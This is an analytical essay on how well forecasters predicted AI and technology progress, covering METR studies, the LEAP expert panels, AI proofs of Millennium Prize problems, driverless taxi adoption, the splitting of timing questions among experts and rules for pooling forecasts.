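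Whether a forecast came true can depend on how someone interprets it. jessicata judged Amodei's forecast about code false "in the relevant sense", and refused to count every line of code because anyone can write a program that generates millions of lines. jessicata thought a fairer measure would be closer to the code that large technology companies adopt. One reader guessed that Amodei had meant economically useful code. The discussion also included a link to an evaluation that found the claim false even within Anthropic.

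The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's 50% horizon was 27 hours in November, which implies about 11 hours at the end of June if it doubled every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon was only about 3 hours in May. His prediction was therefore probably right for a 50% success rate, but wrong for 80%.

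### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A survey by AI Digest avoids some of these problems because everyone answered the same questions about 2025 in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 participants as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

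| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
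| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the tests of ability, these forecasts were good compared with those of the other groups. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Participants did worse on what would happen outside the laboratory. They greatly underestimated how much money the companies would make, and they expected public concern about AI to be roughly three times as high as it was.

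Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers gave participants a combined revenue rate of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

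### When AI made programmers slower

Programming tools were the clearest case of specialists expecting too much. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Before the results came out, it asked economists and machine-learning experts how much time the AI would save. The programmers also forecast the saving, then estimated it again afterwards.

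The table converts the answers into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also gives the result as a 19% slowdown. Knowing how AI works didn't help the machine-learning experts, who were wrong by almost exactly as much as the economists. The programmers had used the tools and still believed AI had saved them time. The trial was small, and AI might have helped more on unfamiliar projects, but all the forecasts were for these programmers and these tasks.

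METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported signs that AI was now speeding programmers up, but it considered the data unreliable. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. If AI saved the most time on those tasks, the experiment would have understated its benefit.

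A new design avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI. But if a newer model helps that much more than an older one, the experts of 2025 may have been right that AI would save time but expected it too soon.

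### Knowledge, or an optimism that suited the period

People close to the technology predicted AI's capabilities better than most others did. One explanation is that they knew more, since company leaders see new models months before anyone else. Another is that they were optimists who happened to be forecasting during a period of fast progress. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to go and work for the companies developing them. If that is why insiders give early dates, we should expect their forecasts to look good only when progress is fast.

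Several results fit this second explanation. In the XPT, experts beat superforecasters on AI but did worse on hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slow. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecasts went from "just right" to much too slow without any obvious loss of knowledge, because the pace of progress had changed. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the others did. They were very slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. AI progressed about as fast in 2025 as the typical participant expected, so expecting faster progress didn't make forecasts more accurate.

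LEAP's results are evidence against both explanations, at least for ordinary employees. If working in AI gave people much better information, or attracted much more optimistic people, the industry members' forecasts should have differed from those of the economists and policy specialists. The institute compared its four groups of experts in pairs on many questions, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would be expected to by chance. But we can't learn much from this about the few people who see the most advanced unreleased models, because only about a quarter of the industry members worked at the leading companies.

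A forecaster could also have done well just by expecting the recent trend to continue, without secret information or a hopeful temperament. Todd says he made some of his early errors because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. He now thinks that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so AI may be only a few doublings away from a high score on a test where it now scores almost nothing. Anyone could have learned both lessons from published data. However, someone who always extends the latest trend risks being badly wrong when it ends.

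Better evidence that insiders have information outsiders lack came in November 2026, when METR published a heavily redacted study of AI research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the findings very unexpected, although they are among the forecasters who expect advanced AI soonest and several of them had worked on *AI 2027*.

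These outsiders had been forecasting when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After reading METR's estimate, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They moved their forecasts earlier by a year or more within days, as they should if insiders do know more. But they were already inclined to expect fast progress, and they published so quickly that they warned readers their modelling might contain errors. A more sceptical group's reaction to the same study would be a better test of whether insiders know more.

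## Who foresaw that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2026?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for each. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed; P versus NP, which is about what computers can solve quickly; and the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which is about the shapes of spaces. Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026), but he turned the money down.

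AI solved a second Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and a third in November. In 2025, the head of an AI company, the president of the Clay Institute and hundreds of forecasters had given their views on whether AI would solve one.

### The forecasts

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, and might do it within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. That June, the Clay Institute's president said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes both remarks because panel members cited them to explain their forecasts, so at least nobody picked them afterwards because of how they had turned out.

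In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters, the public and every type of expert gave similar answers, but individuals disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

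Panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis and the gold medals that AI had just won at the Mathematical Olympiad. They also thought mathematics suited AI because a computer can check the answers. Sceptics replied that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon and needs only known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. One specialist wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics at all. Others thought such work would need "entirely new architectures".

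Forecasters on Metaculus expected a longer wait. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2033 when Hassabis spoke, August 2035 in August 2025, and December 2035 in June 2026, three months before the first proof. Fewer than 20 people had answered, so a few new forecasters could explain the change. In November 2025, 230 people answering isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one. Another 21 people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved, by anyone, in 2059.

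### How Dan Mayland reached 40%

We know most about the reasoning of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP. He explained it in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Mayland's estimate depended on how the question defined its terms. AI would count as having "substantially assisted" if five mathematicians specialising in the field agreed that its part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. "Solve" meant that the Clay Institute had to recognise the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable journal, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the answer to be yes by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to approve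 it almost as soon as the two years were up. Mayland gave this a 2% chance.

For the later dates, Mayland looked for a base rate, meaning how often such events had happened before. The interviewer suggested one solution every 25 years, since mathematicians had solved one problem since 2000. Mayland thought this too generous, because the problems had been around for roughly a hundred years on average before anyone offered a prize. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of another within five years is about 18%. If each of the seven problems is instead counted as a hundred years old, the rate is one solution per 700 problem-years, and the chance that any of the other six is solved within five years is about 4%. Both figures include solutions by people working without AI.

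Mayland didn't know how much weight to give AI's scores on mathematics tests. The hardest tests seemed more similar to the Millennium problems than the Olympiad did, but still not very similar. He also reminded himself that a problem can be extremely hard for people and fairly easy for a machine, so mathematicians' long failure to solve one might be little guide to whether AI could.

Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Mayland said he was forecasting whether the head of Google DeepMind was "a serious person or not", and described this part of the job as being "a bullshit filter". He didn't say how he decided, but his forecast was so far above the base rate that he must have believed much of what Hassabis said.

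Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He might have believed too much hype or underestimated how fast AI would improve. He thought the second was more likely, because DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI wasn't going to get worse. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, by which time he thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI.

Mayland was more optimistic about some uses of AI than others. He predicted that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert predicted 7.3%. He expected regulators and the physical work of expanding to new cities to slow the companies down. A mathematical proof faces neither obstacle until someone seeks official recognition for it.

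### Two proofs in three months

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations can break down. A fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours of AI work. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, put the cost in the millions of dollars.

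Even the people who built the system were surprised. OpenAI had started a week earlier by trying its new model on all six remaining problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," its researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach behind the proof, told Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that they were "a little bit in shock".

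An argument over credit began at once. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had just solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had begun its effort only after hearing about their work, and he asked whether its model had been trained on the drafts they had entered into Codex. OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted the effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

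The dispute over who deserves the credit matters very little for judging the forecasts. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also relied on AI, and their first proof was AI-generated, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis came next. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to attack the problem, found a new result but couldn't resolve the hypothesis. On November 20, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof made with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that it took months of expert-guided work and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On November 21, the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people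 had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

Hassabis's estimate was very close for the field as a whole. He said 12 to 18 months, and the first proof came after about 20. It solved the problem that the press had named. But he had been talking about DeepMind's own project, and two of its rivals produced the proofs. The Clay president gave no date, but "very far away" is hard to reconcile with a proof 15 months later.

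### What the question counted as a solution

LEAP's panel forecast when the Clay Institute would recognise a proof found by AI, not when AI would find one. The institute hasn't recognised one. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), it accepted that a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists. But it said the principles behind its rules remained valid, and it still saw value in an unhurried evaluation.

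The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no. Mayland's 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and the median expert's 10% will get 0.01. Neither score will be evidence of who understood AI, because someone who thought the problems would last another century and someone who was certain that AI would solve one in 2026 should both have given a number close to zero.

The experts' answers suggest that many missed or ignored this rule. A quarter gave 3% or less for 2027, as the two-year wait warrants. But another quarter gave 20% or more, probably because they were forecasting when a problem would be solved and didn't allow for the wait. Their forecasts will score worse, even though they better anticipated what AI was about to do.

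The 2030 forecasts are also hard to interpret, because each combines a judgement about whether AI would produce a solution with one about whether the institute would recognise it in time. Mayland's 40% could reflect a 67% chance that AI would produce a solution early enough, multiplied by a 60% chance that the institute would then recognise it by 2030. Another forecaster could agree with him about AI but give the institute only a 30% chance of acting in time, which produces the median expert's 20%. Mayland thought the question's detailed terms might explain why other people's forecasts were so much lower than his.

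If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in mid-2027, the institute can't recognise it before mid-2029, and the Poincaré prize took more than seven years. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) also lets the institute award no prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. It's hard to see how a journal could referee 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis, though the institute can relax its publication requirements. So the answer for 2030 may also be no. Mayland would then score 0.16 and the median expert 0.04, even though AI solved two of the problems more than four years before the deadline.

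It would have been better to ask separately when a proof would pass a computer check and how long the institute would take to recognise it. Mayland knew the rules separated these events, but he couldn't express his view of each in a single percentage.

### Two to one

Suppose the institute recognises one of the proofs by 2030. Mayland gave this a 40% chance and the median expert gave it 20%, so the result would favour Mayland by two to one. A reader who had trusted them equally should then put the chance that Mayland is the better guide at 67%. A reader who had favoured the median expert by three to one would still favour the expert, but only by three to two.

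If the institute has recognised neither proof by then, the result will favour the median expert over Mayland by only four to three, because the median expert gave that outcome an 80% chance and Mayland gave it 60%.

It takes many questions to tell such forecasters apart. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events a 40% chance, the other gives each 20%, and 40% is correct. In ten questions, about four of the events will happen. Each event that happens doubles the odds in favour of the better forecaster, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by three-quarters. After ten questions the odds are still less than three to one (2⁴ × 0.75⁶ = 2.8), and they reach 23 to one only after about thirty. The Riemann proof isn't a separate test, since it came from the same burst of progress.

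Hassabis and the Clay president disagreed much more sharply, so we could learn more about them from the outcome, but neither gave a probability. If Hassabis meant a 70% chance of a proof by the end of 2026 and the president meant 2%, the outcome favours Hassabis by 35 to one. If they meant 50% and 10%, the ratio is only five to one. Either way, the outcome is evidence about Hassabis's forecasts in mathematics, and Musk's and Altman's predictions for 2025 were still wrong.

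## Which experts should be asked about which part of a timing question?

LEAP's question about the Millennium problems combined forecasts about AI and a mathematics institute, and a panelist could be right about only one of them. "When will this technology transform society?" combines at least five forecasts. The technology has to work, it has to become cheap enough to sell, regulators have to allow it, people have to start using it, and their use has to change what they earn or produce. Different people have evidence about each of these.

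| Question | Who has evidence | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work? | Technologists | Unpublished results and remaining obstacles |
| What will it cost? | Manufacturers and people who study past prices | How quickly similar products became cheaper |
| Will it be legal? | Regulators, lawyers and policy researchers | How long approval takes and what can stop it |
| Will people use it? | Customers and researchers who study how technologies spread | How long buyers keep old equipment, and what they distrust |
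| What will it change? | Economists | What earlier inventions did to output, jobs and wages |

The table has no row for generalist forecasters. They can help with any of the questions by finding out how often similar things have happened, but they rarely have evidence that the other experts lack.

Someone can be good at one of these questions and poor at another. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting the state of AI in each year up to 2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the essay's claims. Most of the technical ones held up, including the move from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo had expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It had China centralising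 its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

This is mostly one man's record, and Nardo chose which claims to list. But it fits the XPT, where experts expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. It also fits Tichy's finding that specialists were most optimistic about innovations that depend on people changing their habits.

### Multiplying the answers

Suppose technologists give a 60% chance that a capability will exist by 2035, and experts on adoption give a 30% chance that it will be widely used within five years of its arrival. Together, these estimates imply at least an 18% chance of wide use by 2040 (0.6 × 0.3).

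The true figure should be higher, because 18% covers only the path in which the capability exists by 2035 and spreads within five years. It leaves out other paths to wide use, such as a capability that arrives in 2029 and takes nine years to spread, or one that arrives in 2037 and takes three.

We can estimate how much these other paths add if the experts give a few more numbers. Suppose the technologists' 60% consists of a 25% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 35% chance between 2031 and 2035, and the adoption experts give a 50% chance of wide use within ten years. The early arrivals then contribute 12.5 percentage points (0.25 × 0.5) and the later ones at least 10.5 (0.35 × 0.3), for a total of at least 23%. Arrivals after 2035 might add another point.

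The lower bound holds only if the adoption experts were picturing the version of the technology that would exist by 2035. If their 30% was for a polished product of the 2040s, they might give only 15% for the rougher 2035 version, and the bound would fall to 9%. Whoever asks them should therefore describe what the technologists expect to exist by then.

If one group answers both parts, it has to guess about the other group's subject. Technologists asked only about wide use by 2040 might say 45%, because they assume that three-quarters of working inventions catch on within five years. Adoption experts might say 9%, because they privately give the capability only a 30% chance of existing. Each group would be relying on a guess that the other could have corrected, yet they would seem to disagree about the technology's whole future.

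Separate answers are also easier to update. If the capability appears in 2031, the first probability becomes 100% and the chance of wide use by 2036 becomes 30%. Someone given only the 18% figure wouldn't know how far to raise it.

Some parts of a timing question can go to people who aren't specialists. *Just Released CSET Paper* (Page, 2022) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started with a vague question about the future relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. CSET broke the question into measurable parts and gave those to the crowd on its forecasting site, partly to settle a disagreement among experts.

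### Telling technologists about the rest of the problem

Splitting a question between groups of experts keeps them apart, but they could also learn from each other. In 2021, Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan proposed a method that goes back and forth between technical experts and people who know about adoption and public policy, so that each group can take account of the other's judgements. They wanted to correct experts' ranges for a technology's future cost and performance, which are often too narrow, as they were in the energy forecasts.

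They supported the proposal with a pilot study of one part of it. Forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology's future gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

This is encouraging, because people whose ranges are too narrow should widen them, but a wider range isn't always better. Someone who says fusion power will arrive between 2030 and 2200 will probably be right but won't help anybody plan. The briefings could also have widened the ranges without moving a median date that was too early. And because the other forecasters received no help, the briefings may have widened the ranges simply by reminding people that many things can go wrong, whatever their content.

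The pilot did not test the procedure's main idea, the exchange between the two groups. We don't know whether technologists and regulators would change their dates after hearing from each other. A confident group might also persuade the other of something false. To find out, researchers would have to run the whole procedure on technologies whose timing will be known within a few years, and compare its forecasts with those of technical experts working alone.

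### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis already work, so forecasts about them now depend mostly on the later questions. In LEAP's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what percentage of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. A car counted if it met Level 4 of an engineering standard, meaning it can drive without a person ready to take over, though perhaps only in certain areas. The institute told the panel that such cars had provided 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024.

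Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3%. He had concluded that trips were doubling every year, based on a Goldman Sachs analysis and figures from Waymo, which ran the cars in the baseline. Three doublings take 0.27% to 2.2%, and three more take it to 17.3%, his forecast for 2030.

The experts' 7.3% is 27 times the baseline, so the share would have to triple every year for three years. But their median for 2030 was only 20%, compared with the public's 12%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Going from 7.3% to 20% in three years takes growth of only about 40% a year. The experts and Mayland therefore nearly agreed about 2030 but disagreed about whether most of the growth would come before or after 2027.

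Mayland had read the panel's explanations, though he described his account of the gap as speculation. He thought the experts had assumed driverless cars would spread about as quickly as AI improved. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies expand city by city. He also doubted that the most optimistic projections had allowed for the factories and money needed to build so many cars.

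He then imagined how his forecast might fail. It would be too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla managed to turn cars already on the road into driverless taxis, and too high if an accident led to a backlash from regulators. A single year without growth would halve his forecasts, to 1.1% for 2027 and 8.6% for 2030.

Something like that backlash began in November 2026. California banned Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars drove into construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city it serves, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The state's motor vehicle department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban doesn't cover ordinary streets, so it may only slow growth. Still, an engineer who knew exactly how well the cars drove in 2025 would have had little reason to expect a ban that month.

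The latest figures cover only particular states and cities, so it is hard to say who is ahead. By September 2026, Waymo was running driverless taxis in 13 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It completed 1.53 million rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The research firm YipitData estimated that driverless taxis accounted for 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

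Those city shares look much higher than either forecast, but most of the country has no driverless taxis. Doubling every year since 2024 would bring the national share to about 1.1% at the end of 2026, and tripling would bring it to 2.4%. If driverless cars provided 15% of trips wherever they operate, the national share would be about 1% with 7% of the country's ride-hailing trips in those places, and 2.4% with 16%. We can't tell from the city figures which forecast is closer, especially since they measure spending and not trips.

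Evidence on the other questions is mixed. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concluded that driverless taxis were technically feasible, but that the costs of developing software, setting up in a city and expanding were slowing their spread. It expected large numbers of them in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, with Europe remaining cautious until at least 2030. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, which must raise the cost of each trip.

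In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of people in the field, the expected date for large-scale driverless taxis worldwide slipped from 2029 to 2030, and the date for city trials of fully self-driving private cars slipped from 2030 to 2032. This happened even though driverless taxis had started running in their first cities. Experts who correctly predicted that the cars would work could still be too early about what came afterwards.

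*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause. If it is, a technology can affect some people's incomes while it still provides only a small share of the country's trips, so forecasters shouldn't assume that economic effects require wide use.

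### The same AI, different growth

The best example of splitting a question about AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's working paper on AI's economic effects, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026. Participants first gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the economy under each scenario, and also without assuming any scenario. This separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how that progress would affect the economy.

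The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. In the moderate scenario, driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as the people who do the work now.

The groups held similar views about AI. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, the superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Their forecasts of economic growth over the next few years were also close, even when they assumed rapid progress, but their forecasts for the late 2040s were further apart. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as AI specialists.

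| Group | 2025–2029, given rapid progress | 2045–2049, given rapid progress | 2045–2049, no scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and at 5.3% it doubles in about 13. Even 5.3% is far below the growth of around 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. The economists' figure of 3.5% is lower than US growth between 1951 and 1973, which averaged about 4%.

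The researchers then split the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 by source. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, but these results suggest the opposite.

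Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if an economist at 6.7% and another at 20% both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to annual growth, their growth forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points (0.133 × 1). If both thought it would bring growth of 30%, their forecasts would be almost four points apart. Among economists told to assume rapid progress, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points. How fast AI improves matters little to these growth forecasts because few economists expect even very capable AI to change growth much.

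A later LEAP survey supports this. In February 2026, its panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants had, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of who disagrees about what. Two people who both assumed "rapid progress" may have imagined different AI, one with excellent robots and one without, and the method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this had little effect, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The survey also showed participants a lot of historical data, which may have kept their forecasts close to past growth. Only 27 of the participants worked at AI companies, so the study may have missed the most extreme views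 in the industry.

Whether one asks economists or AI specialists matters little for forecasts of AI's abilities, since their answers are so similar, but it matters a lot for forecasts of growth in the 2040s. Economists have studied how earlier inventions affected growth, and AI specialists mostly haven't, which is a reason to prefer the economists' 3.5%. But no earlier invention could do most of the work that people do, so the economists' usual advantage may be smaller in the rapid scenario than in the others. Their own ranges show this, with the median economist's running from 1% to 7% for the late 2040s.

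The survey also covered adoption. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 62% of their working hours in 2050, the median AI specialist 60%, and the median superforecaster 33%. Yet the superforecasters expected slightly faster growth than the economists did. They may have thought that AI would do more work without people, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them. This puzzle is visible only because the survey covered both adoption and growth.

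### When splitting misleads

Splitting a question into steps can make a forecast worse if the steps aren't independent. Suppose a technology has to pass five steps, and experts give each an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all five is 33% (0.8⁵). But if all five depend on one thing, such as a much cheaper battery, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all of them succeed could be as high as 80%. Multiplying would then understate the chance of success, and with enough steps it can make almost any outcome look improbable.

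Multiplying also counts only the paths that someone thought of. In the example with the capability that exists by 2035, suppose a different technology has an independent 10% chance of doing the same job by 2040. The chance that at least one is in wide use rises from 18% to 26%. Mayland's worry about Tesla concerned a second path to driverless taxis, which would avoid much of the slow work of building a new fleet.

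A product reported as "18%" can look more exact than it is. If technologists could reasonably have said anything from 45% to 75%, and adoption experts anything from 15% to 50%, the product could be anything from 7% to 38%.

People may also find it hard to answer the parts consistently. The Chicago study fitted curves to each economist's answers, and between 11% and 21% of the results, depending on the question, were impossible. In these cases, the economist's overall range was too narrow to fit with what they had said about rapid progress and how likely it was. The curves may have caused some of these problems, but superforecasters had fewer of them and the public had more, which suggests that many were real mistakes.

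Asking each expert to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, and telling them how, can fix most of these problems. An adoption expert who is told that cheap batteries made the technology possible will take them into account, so the multiplied answer will reflect them. The Chicago study did this by describing its scenarios before it asked about growth. Using fewer steps also helps, because there are fewer links between them to get wrong. The estimates being multiplied can be ranges as well as single numbers.

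Missing paths are harder to deal with, because nobody can ask about a path they haven't thought of. One check is to ask a separate group, perhaps of generalists, for the chance of the final outcome without mentioning any steps. If the step-by-step estimate is 18% and the direct estimate is 40%, someone should find out why. The generalists may know of another path, or they may have overlooked regulation. Mayland compared his answer with the experts' in this way, which at least gave him a specific point to debate.

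It still makes sense to match experts to questions, even though the Forecasting Research Institute's four groups of experts on LEAP often agreed. Everyone on that panel answered the same questions, mostly about outcomes that combine several of the five parts, and they had read much of the same news. An economist who is asked about programming tests will probably repeat what computer scientists have said in public. Similar answers therefore don't make the economist a useful second source on programming, or the computer scientist a useful one on wages.

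## How should differing estimates be combined?

Experts will disagree even when they answer only the questions they know about, and anyone who has to act on their answers needs a single forecast. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that a technology will arrive by 2035 at 2%, 20% and 60%. Three simple rules can combine these into one number.

| Rule | Combined forecast | If the lowest forecast were 0.01% |
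|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle forecast) | 20% | 20% |
| Average of probabilities | 27% | 27% |
| Average of log-odds | 16% | 3% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 60% is odds of 1.5. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root. The result here is 0.197, which is a probability of 16% (0.197 ÷ 1.197).

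Changing the sceptic's forecast from 2% to 0.01% barely affects the result under the first two rules, but affects it greatly under the third. This sensitivity helps if the sceptic has found a reason why the design can't work, and does harm if the sceptic is careless with small numbers. Under the log-odds rule, a forecast of exactly 0% overrides everyone else's. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes a convention for this case that sets the combined forecast to 0%, or to 50% if someone else has said 100%.

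### Why the forecasts differ

The right rule depends on why the estimates differ. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) apply several rules to forecasts of 30% and 80%. Averaging the probabilities gives 55%, which is correct if only one of the forecasts applies and each is equally likely to be the one. Averaging the log-odds gives 57%, which is correct if, for example, both forecasters are reporting the same evidence. Multiplying the odds gives 63%, which is correct if the forecasters started from 50% and then saw independent evidence.

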